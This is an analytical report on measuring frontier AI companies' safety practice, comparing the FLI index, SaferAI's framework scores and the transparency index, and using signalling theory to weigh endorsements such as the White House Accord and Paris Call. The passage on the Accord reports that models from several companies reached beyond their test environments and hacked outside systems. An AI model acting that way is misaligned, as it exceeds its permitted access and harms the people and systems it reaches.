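| Information Sharing (10) | Disclosure and policy positions | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Existential Safety covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and Governance & Accountability covers company structure and whistleblowing.

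Anthropic's lead comes mostly from areas other than testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in Risk Assessment, and the institute ranks OpenAI first in that category because OpenAI tests for a broader range of risks. An outsider who cares most about how thoroughly a company tests its models would therefore see much less difference between the three than there is in their overall scores.

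Individual domains also mix the four things. In Governance & Accountability, for example, the reviewers gave Meta some credit for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company. The single grade of D+ hides this difference between Meta's written policy and its conduct.

### SaferAI's study of written frameworks

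SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, measures written rules alone. Its researchers assessed the frameworks of 12 companies (Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and gave each criterion a weight according to its importance. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

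- identifying risks;
- analysing risks and setting limits on them;
- treating risks, for example by securing models and preventing misuse;
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

The researchers scored every framework on every criterion, from 0 percent if the framework did not mention it to 100 percent if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Unlike the FLI index, the paper lets readers trace each of the 780 scores to a quotation and the reasoning behind the score.

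| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

Of the other seven companies, G42 scored 24 percent, Microsoft and Amazon 18, NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses. The median across all 12 companies was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

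Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is so small that raising Google DeepMind's score on two or three criteria from 25 to 50 percent would reverse it. With 65 criteria, each such change adds about 0.4 points to the overall score if the criterion has average weight. Stelling and colleagues attribute the lead to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording.

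xAI's result shows how far written rules can diverge from a broader assessment. Its framework scored only four points below Google DeepMind's, yet its overall score in the FLI index is less than a third as high. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what their frameworks promise, and cite xAI's release of a model without the model card its framework had led readers to expect. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process would work. A company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that is much too high.

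Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*), and the Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for weakening that commitment. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. A comparison for late 2026 should use those ratings instead of the paper's scores.

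SaferAI's results are also only a partial check on the FLI index. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but the institute took the structure of its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the FLI index may have missed it too.

### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company meets an indicator if it has published a particular piece of information about how it built its main model, what the model can do, or how people use it.

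Many of these indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing its web crawler's name and how websites can opt out, but no point on the main sources of user data in its training. This information matters to publishers and users, but neither score is much evidence of whether Anthropic tests its models' ability to help with biological weapons.

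The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators for 2025, so part of the general decline may reflect a stricter list.

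The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports on themselves and found that those that did scored considerably higher. Anthropic and xAI submitted none, so the team searched for their information itself. Anthropic still met almost every indicator that OpenAI met, as well as others that OpenAI did not.

The indicators on risk, evaluations and outside testing are more useful for judging safety practice than the total score. IBM's total of 95 shows that it discloses far more than its competitors, but not that it is better prepared than Anthropic for dangerous capabilities.

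### Policy positions inside the FLI score

The FLI index partly measures companies' policy positions, which is a problem for anyone comparing the two. One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers what companies said and did about SB 1047, SB 53 and other bills. Supporting safety laws can therefore raise a company's safety score. Signatures of the EU Code are double counted in the same way.

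If all indicators in a domain counted equally, this one would make up a tenth of its domain's score. The domain is a sixth of the overall score, so the indicator would count for under 2 percent of the total. But reviewers choose their own weights, and the grading scale gives them reason to weight policy more heavily. To earn an A, a company should advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards, and an F is for a company whose messaging "actively undermines safety regulation". In their comments on the domain, reviewers also criticised OpenAI's changing position on state laws and called Google DeepMind uncooperative on policy.

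Besides the EU Code indicator, at least one other of the ten records a position. It covers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the whole domain. The result is approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for the domains. Averaging the letters for the other five domains gives Anthropic 2.40, OpenAI 1.98, Google DeepMind 1.80, Meta 1.00 and xAI 0.34. The order of the five American companies doesn't change. The same calculation with all six domains gives Anthropic 2.55 and OpenAI 2.10, so leaving one out narrows the gap between them only from 0.45 to 0.42.

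That removes the direct overlap, but companies' policy positions may still have influenced their grades for practice. The institute gave every reviewer the full set of evidence, including the pages on lobbying. A reviewer who admired Anthropic's support for SB 53 might have graded its testing a little more generously, perhaps without noticing. The institute's description of Governance & Accountability also mentions companies' "public and legislative messaging", although none of its four indicators covers this. Only a panel that graded practice without seeing the companies' policy records could rule out this influence.

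The overlap also affects how to read one of the institute's main findings, that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute reached this conclusion by contrasting executives' reassuring remarks with their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, so it counted lobbying as conduct. The finding is good evidence that executives' words can differ from their companies' lobbying, but it doesn't show whether lobbying predicts how companies test and secure their models.

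### What outsiders can't see about security

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and could train away its refusals. How well a company protects its weights is therefore among the most important facts about its safety practice, but also among the least visible. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks their models pose to others, which doesn't show how well they protect their weights.

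METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to protect model weights in 11 of 12 frameworks. Because nearly every company makes this promise, it does little to distinguish them, and outsiders usually can't check whether a company keeps it.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. A company could let an independent auditor inspect its defences and publish only the conclusion. Until such audits are routine, a company that has reported no theft may have strong security, may have attracted no capable attacker, or may not have noticed a theft. A high overall score in any current scorecard doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

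### Publishing a framework no longer sets a company apart

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one is weaker evidence about a company than it was before 2026. All five American companies in the index have a framework, so the credit the index still gives for having one distinguishes them from Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but not from one another.

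The frameworks still differ in content. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with naming an officer responsible for its framework and providing for outside reviews. It criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership override its safety advisory group, and xAI for not defining who makes decisions. SB 53 leaves companies much freedom on these points, so their choices are more informative than the fact that they published a framework.

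A company may also publish its safety commitments in more than one document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. An outsider should record which document contains each promise, because the state may be able to enforce the promises in one document but not the other.

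### Why incident counts can mislead

A count of known incidents is an unreliable measure of a company's safety practice because it depends on both how many incidents occurred and what share became public. If one company has four incidents and publishes all of them, while another has ten and only two become public, the first looks twice as bad even though it had fewer than half as many. An outsider can't correct the counts without knowing each company's share, which a secretive company conceals.

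The same problem affects judgements about testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute rightly reported this as a weakness, but OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside testing related to internal use. The others may have done the same or worse. If companies lose points for disclosing such details but not for withholding them, they will disclose less in the next survey.

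The reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some said there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. Neither observation shows that an employee with a safety concern would be protected.

Incidents that outsiders discover are a fairer basis for comparison, because the company doesn't decide whether they become public. But a company with hundreds of millions of users attracts more journalists, researchers and lawsuits than a small one, so more of its failures will come to light. Companies' responses to incidents are often easier to compare than the number of incidents. The institute's new indicator on major incidents improves on a simple count by covering the response as well as the harm.

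### FLI as a judge

Besides supporting SB 53, the institute campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute's panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators also reward companies for dealing with the institute itself, one for completing its survey and the other for endorsing its superintelligence statement.

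Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its models' weights, so its business customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. A developer that releases its model weights can't monitor how people use them or stop customers from removing safeguards, and the index counts protection against such changes. A reader who thinks open models reduce other dangers, such as concentrated power, might judge these indicators differently. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish one and hadn't when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Meta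 had published one while it was still releasing open models.

To limit bias, the institute has reviewers, rather than its staff, assign the grades, and it says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. It used the same search methods for every company, and it publishes the evidence and survey answers, so companies can point out errors. But staff still choose the indicators and assemble the evidence, and readers can't see individual reviewers' grades.

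The panel would distort a comparison between companies if it favoured those that share its views. Strictness alone wouldn't, because it would lower every company's grade. The panel sharply criticised Anthropic for its military work and for weakening its promise to pause, which counts against simple favouritism. xAI also scored lowest of the five American companies in SaferAI's study and in the transparency index, so its place at the bottom of that group doesn't depend on the institute's grades.

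### Recommended measures

An outsider testing whether policy positions predict practice should keep the measures below separate, date each one, and leave out anything that is itself a policy position, such as signing the EU Code.

| Measure | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Whether it has measurable thresholds, a named person or body that can stop a release, and outside audits | Every large developer must now publish a framework, so only the content separates them |
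| Changes to the framework | Each promise the company adds, weakens or drops, with the date | A score from one date can't show whether promises last |
| Promised tests | Whether each system card reports the tests the framework promised, and whether it came out with the model | The company set the standard itself, so it can't object that the standard is unfair |
| Outside testing | Who tested the model, who paid, whether they could publish, and whether they finished before wide internal use | A company may control its testers or bring them in too late |
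| Resistance to misuse | Results of outside tests that treat every company's models alike | The results don't depend on what companies disclose |
| Incidents | Those that outsiders found, listed separately from those the company reported, with its response to each | A single count penalises honest companies |
| Protection of model weights | "Unknown", unless there is an independent audit or a confirmed theft | A promise of security is not evidence of it |

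These measures take time to collect, and some comparisons need a single number for each company. The best available is the FLI score without Information Sharing, because it covers all five American companies and removes the direct overlap with policy positions. Any comparison is worth running both with and without that domain. If supporters of safety laws score higher only when it is included, the result reflects how the institute built the index, not how the companies behave.

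## When a statement of support carries information

Endorsing a safety bill is evidence that a company is careful only if careful companies endorse such bills more often than careless ones do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose 40 percent of companies are careful, and an outsider knows nothing about a company except that it has backed a bill. If 90 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of careless ones would back the bill, then out of 100 companies, 36 are careful endorsers (90 percent of 40) and 36 are careless endorsers (60 percent of 60). The endorsement raises the estimated probability that this company is careful from 40 percent to only 50 percent. If instead 60 percent of careful companies and 10 percent of careless ones would back the bill, there are 24 careful endorsers and 6 careless ones, and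 the estimate rises to 80 percent.

Careful companies endorse less often in the second case, yet an endorsement is much better evidence there, because the ratio of the two rates is 6 instead of 1.5. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the endorsement = odds before × (rate among careful companies ÷ rate among careless companies)

Before considering the endorsement, the odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 6 gives 4 to 1. The same rule applies to companies that don't endorse.

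| Share that endorses (careful, careless) | Estimate after an endorsement | Estimate after no endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 60%, 10% | 80% | 23% |

When most companies endorse a policy, as in the first row, an outsider learns more from the few that don't. An endorsement raises the estimate by 10 points, while its absence lowers it by 26.

These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and five American developers are too few to estimate them from. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows why it matters whether a careless company would have made the same endorsement.

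Endorsements are weaker evidence than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, an outsider who already knows a company's record needs the endorsement rates of careful and careless companies with similar records. If companies endorse a bill mainly because they already publish the reports it requires, then careful and careless companies that publish such reports may endorse it equally often, in which case the ratio is 1 and the endorsement adds no information. Second, repeated endorsements may not be independent. Two independent endorsements with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the estimate from 40 to 60 percent, but if a company that sends one letter is certain to send the next, the second letter leaves the estimate at 50 percent.

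### Cheap talk

A company that is careless about safety may readily endorse a policy, because a letter of support takes almost no money or effort. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how informative in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

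Their model has a sender, who knows the state of the world, and a receiver, who doesn't but has to act. The receiver's action affects them both, and the sender's message affects them only by influencing that action. If the sender is a company and the receiver a legislator, the state could be how dangerous the company's models are, on a scale from 0 to 1. At first, the legislator considers every value equally likely. The legislator chooses how strict a law to pass, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The company wants the law to be laxer by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the law and its own ideal.

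The company can't credibly report an exact number. If the danger is 0.60 and b is 0.05, a company that expects the legislator to believe it will report 0.55. A legislator who expects this will add 0.05 back, so the company will lower its report further, until exact reports carry no information.

Vague messages can survive. Suppose the company reports only whether the danger is "low", "medium" or "high", and the legislator responds with the midpoint of the range that each word covers. Calling a high danger "medium" would now lower the strictness by a large step, often to a level laxer than even the company wants. For honesty to pay everywhere, a company whose danger lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two words. This requires each range to be 4b longer than the next one up. If the shortest range has length L, the lengths of N ranges add up to

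NL + 2N(N−1)b = 1

L must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017), a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, derives an equivalent condition step by step.

| Gap b | Most messages possible | Reduction in the legislator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

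If only one message is possible, the company says the same thing whatever the danger, so the legislator learns nothing and sets the strictness at 0.5. If the company wants rules 0.05 less strict than the legislator does, three messages are possible: "low" covers dangers from 0 to 0.53, "medium" from 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" from 0.87 to 1. Such a company is therefore vaguest when it says the danger is low and most precise when it says the danger is high. The pattern is reversed for a company that wants stricter rules than the legislator does, perhaps because they would hurt its rivals more, so its warnings are its vaguest messages.

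The table shows the most that cheap talk can achieve. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. He also notes that the words are pure convention, so the sender could use football team names instead. The word "support" in a company's letter is informative only if companies in different situations choose different words.

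### Where the model fits badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows b, the gap between the sender's interests and its own. A legislator usually doesn't know how far a company's interests are from the public's, and that gap may change when the company raises money or falls behind a competitor. A company also speaks to several audiences at once, so a letter that a legislator reads as advice on a bill may be meant mainly for customers, or for employees who care about safety.

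A real bill also has many provisions, and legislators may not know what each would do. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied an expert advising someone who has many possible actions and little idea of their effects. They found an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the equilibria favour the person being advised. If frontier AI is closer to the complex case, a legislator could follow a company's advice and pass a law that works, but still get the law the company prefers.

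Some of what companies report isn't cheap talk. Navin Kartik's paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. The second kind of model roughly fits test results that an outside evaluator could repeat. A company with good results has a strong reason to publish them, so an outsider can reasonably be suspicious when a company publishes none.

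The biggest problem is that the legislator wants to know how strict a law should be, while someone judging a company's safety practice wants to know whether the company is careful. In the model, a company with more dangerous AI systems also wants a somewhat stricter law, and this interest, which it shares with the legislator, makes its messages informative. Companies have no such shared interest with an outsider judging their safety practice. Careful and careless companies both want to be thought careful, so if a statement alone earned trust, every company would make it.

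### Costly signals

A company that wants to show it is careful has to do something a careless company would not copy. Michael Spence described this general solution in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to complete a degree. If the higher pay for graduates is worth the effort to able people but not to the less able, only able people will get degrees. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if it taught nothing useful.

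According to Dean, signalling is honest when the costs differ between types, so that nobody has an incentive to lie. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $50 million to any AI company. Letting an independent auditor inspect its safeguards and publish the findings costs a careful company $20 million. It costs a careless one $80 million, because the auditor will find problems that delay its next model. Only the careful company will agree to the audit. An audit that was equally expensive for both companies wouldn't distinguish them, because both would agree at $20 million and neither would at $80 million. The audit distinguishes them only when the value of the reputation lies between their two costs.

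By this standard, some expensive acts are poor signals. Anthropic's $20 million gift to the pro-regulation group Public First Action would have cost a careless company just as much. The gift helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones only to the extent that the laws it promotes would cost careless companies more. An expense that is the same for every company may instead show which companies are rich.

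*Signalling*, a textbook chapter on these models, notes that the outcome is often inefficient because people spend money on signals that produce nothing else. Audits are less wasteful than the degrees in Spence's model because they can also find and fix problems.

Endorsing a law is between cheap talk and a costly signal. An endorsement letter is free, but it may help pass a law that costs the company money. The expected cost is roughly how much the endorsement raises the law's chance of passing, multiplied by what the law would cost the endorser. Suppose a law would cost a careful company $5 million, because it already does most of what the law requires, and a careless company $100 million. Suppose also that an endorsement earns goodwill worth $2 million.

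| Effect of the endorsement on the law's chances | Expected cost to a careful company | Expected cost to a careless company | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $50,000 | $1 million | Both |
| 10 percentage points | $500,000 | $10 million | Only the careful company |

The same letter about the same law is informative in the second row but not in the first. Even in the second row, it is uninformative if the law is so weak that a careless company could comply at little cost.

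### The White House Accord

Economists call it pooling when careful and careless companies make the same statement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is about as clear an example as the AI industry offers. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

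1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

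Under another clause, companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The clause is pointed because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

A company that did all this well would be safer than one that didn't. But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and all five main American developers signed it. If careless companies are as likely to sign as careful ones, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and an outsider who thought a company 40 percent likely to be careful should still think it 40 percent likely after it signs.

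Every company had good reasons to sign, whatever its safety practices. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, about 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). Refusing would also have snubbed a president whose goodwill the companies value. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump the year before. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called the document "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026)), so its terms had to be acceptable even to the least careful company.

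The signatures also don't show what the companies want next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Brockman's signature doesn't make that report less likely to be true.

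An outsider learns more from the companies' split over Illinois's SB 315 than from their unanimous support for the voluntary Accord. SB 315 turns one of the Accord's promises, the outside audit, into a legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while CCIA, a trade association that represents Google and Meta, opposed it. xAI took no recorded position. CCIA may have objected to other parts of the bill, so its opposition doesn't prove that Google and Meta dislike audits.

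The White House had already obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those then available (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*). According to The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, most of the points were so vague that the companies could declare success without doing much new.

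A promise that everyone makes can still change what people do. In one of Dean's examples, villagers each know how hard it would be for them to join a hunt, and the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins. Without talking, nobody goes. If they first announce "yes" or "no" and hunt only when everyone has said "yes", those willing to go will say so truthfully. Companies that would spend more on safety if their rivals did could use an accord in this way, and the signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards. However, a villager who doesn't intend to hunt gains nothing by saying "yes", whereas a company gets credit for signing the Accord whether or not it builds the controls. Outsiders can tell the signatories apart only by what they do afterwards, such as whether they publish their auditors' findings.

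### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, divided the main developers. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google and Meta did not. xAI isn't among the signatories either. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so the lists of signatories need a date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI.

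The division is less informative than it looks because the promises are easy to keep. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could agree to this without changing what it already does.

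The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that OpenAI opposed, would have required a similar ability. OpenAI may have objected to other provisions, or changed its mind in the two years since. But it can't be fined for breaking the voluntary promise, so signing it in Paris doesn't show that OpenAI would now accept the duty as law.

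Signing was not closely related to safety practice either. Mistral signed, although it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, while Google, whose DeepMind lab came third, did not. Politics may explain this better than safety does. Mistral is French and the French president was the host, while the United States took part in the discussions but did not sign. Politics would still be only a partial explanation, since the American companies Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

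Google's and Meta's absence also does not amount to a public refusal. A company may decline because it finds a text too strict, too weak or badly drafted, or it may not have decided. Meta's open refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice is stronger evidence because the Code contains specific duties.

### A test for endorsements

The theory and the two cases suggest five questions to ask about any endorsement.

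**Did the company endorse before the outcome was clear?** An endorsement can hurt the company only if it might affect whether the law passes. Meta's praise for SB 53, for example, came too late to affect the legislature's vote. Timing also matters when a company calls for stricter rules just after its models have caused harm. The company may have learned from the experience or may be trying to repair its reputation, and readers can't tell which from the statement alone.

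If every comparable company endorsed a policy, the endorsement can't be used to tell them apart. If some refused, their reasons are worth reading, because a company that objects to one clause differs from one that objects to any duty at all.

A company's support for a law carries more information when the law would bind that company. A company gives up nothing by backing a law that applies only to others. Support for a voluntary declaration, or for a bill whose thresholds exempt the company, is weak evidence of its safety practices.

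**Would the law change what the endorser does?** Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, but it wrote that the law would formalise what it already did. Such an endorser gives up the freedom to drop those practices later. Under SB 53 it doesn't give up much, because it can still weaken its own framework.

**Does the company's lobbying match its public statements?** Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied senders who communicate through two channels, one in which misreporting doesn't directly hurt the sender and one in which it does. An AI company's public statements are close to the first channel, while paid lobbying, political money and requested amendments take more effort to fake. If a company praises a bill in public and its lobbyists ask for weaker amendments, the lobbying is better evidence of what it wants. Federal lobbying reports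 don't record which side a company took, so they rarely show whether its lobbying matches its statements.

| Question | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome was clear? | No law at stake | No law at stake |
| Did rivals refuse? | No, all five developers signed | Google, Meta and xAI did not sign |
| Binding on the endorser? | No | No |
| Would it change what the endorser does? | Yes for a company with no outside auditor or board committee, if it keeps its promise | Very little on outside evaluation; possibly on shutdown |
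| Does lobbying agree? | Doubtful for Google and Meta, whose association opposed Illinois's audit law | Partly: both companies backed that law, but OpenAI had supported preemption in 2025 |

The expected cost of an endorsement is how much it changes the law's chance of passing, multiplied by what the law would cost the endorser. If the law was certain to pass anyway, or would cost the endorser nothing, good answers to the other questions can't make up for that. Even an endorsement that does well on all five questions may show that the company expects to gain commercially.

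The same reasoning applies to opposition. Openly fighting a popular safety bill usually hurts a company's reputation, so a company that does so presumably expects the law to do it more harm. It may lack the safeguards the law would require, or the bill may contain a badly drafted clause that would burden even a careful company. The amendments it asks for are the best guide to which explanation is right. Asking to remove the audits suggests missing safeguards more strongly than asking to fix a definition does.

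## Commercial reasons to back a safety law

An endorsement is strategic if a company makes it because the law serves its commercial or political interests. Even sincere support, backed by hard lobbying, can therefore have little to do with concern about safety. A safety law can benefit a company by burdening its rivals more heavily, requiring only what the company already does, heading off a stricter law or several conflicting ones, or including protection from lawsuits.

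### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with selling below cost to ruin a competitor. Selling below cost loses money now for profits that may never come, whereas raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less. Salop and Scheffman included product standards and other government regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and noted that a mandatory standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

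Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. When a law makes each extra sale more expensive for the rivals, they supply less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

rise in its average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which rivals expand supply in response to the same rise. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, e is 1 and r is 2. If a law adds $10 to rivals' cost of serving one more customer, the price rises by about $4.44, so the dominant firm's profit rises if the law adds less than that to its own cost per customer. If customers are more sensitive to price, with e at 3, the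 price rises by only $2.11.

AI safety laws only partly fit this model. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, so it doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve. But Salop and Scheffman also noted that higher average costs can drive some small firms out of the market and deter others from entering.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, observed that two groups support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays: Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally when the shops are shut. He thought firms were most successful at winning favours through regulation when the law also addressed a widely shared public concern. An AI company could likewise back a safety law for commercial gain, so its support is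 not in itself evidence that its own practices are safe.

Some critics see the large AI companies as the bootleggers. After OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, said the changes could give OpenAI a "moat" against competitors. Newer developers would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI had made much the same point a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura added that the protections might be needed anyway.

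Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has been harsher. In June 2026 he accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear" and said they wanted regulation to stop others catching up and to solidify monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September he called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence", as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). The September accusation is more serious for judging safety practice because it implies that companies talk about safety to hide how little they do about it.

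Mensch has his own commercial interest in the argument. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that serve their own interests by complaining about regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that harms the public. Two of the experts they interviewed mentioned Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

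A more basic problem with the moat argument is that the start-ups Kimura has in mind are largely exempt, because all three state laws reserve their main duties for developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. His argument works only if states later extend the rules to smaller companies. The threshold protects a fast-growing challenger less. Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is €1 billion, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, and at that size the main duties would apply to it if it also trained a large enough model. But a company that large can afford an auditor, and the laws give OpenAI no obvious advantage over Google, which can afford one more easily than OpenAI can.

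A company that wanted a moat would probably ask for lower thresholds or a licence that newcomers would struggle to get. Trade associations that opposed SB 53 as written were the ones who complained that small developers escaped its rules. The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit the moat argument well either. As the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out, large parts of the technology industry fought that bill even though it covered only the largest companies. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had expected it to protect them from competition, they would have had a good reason to support it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

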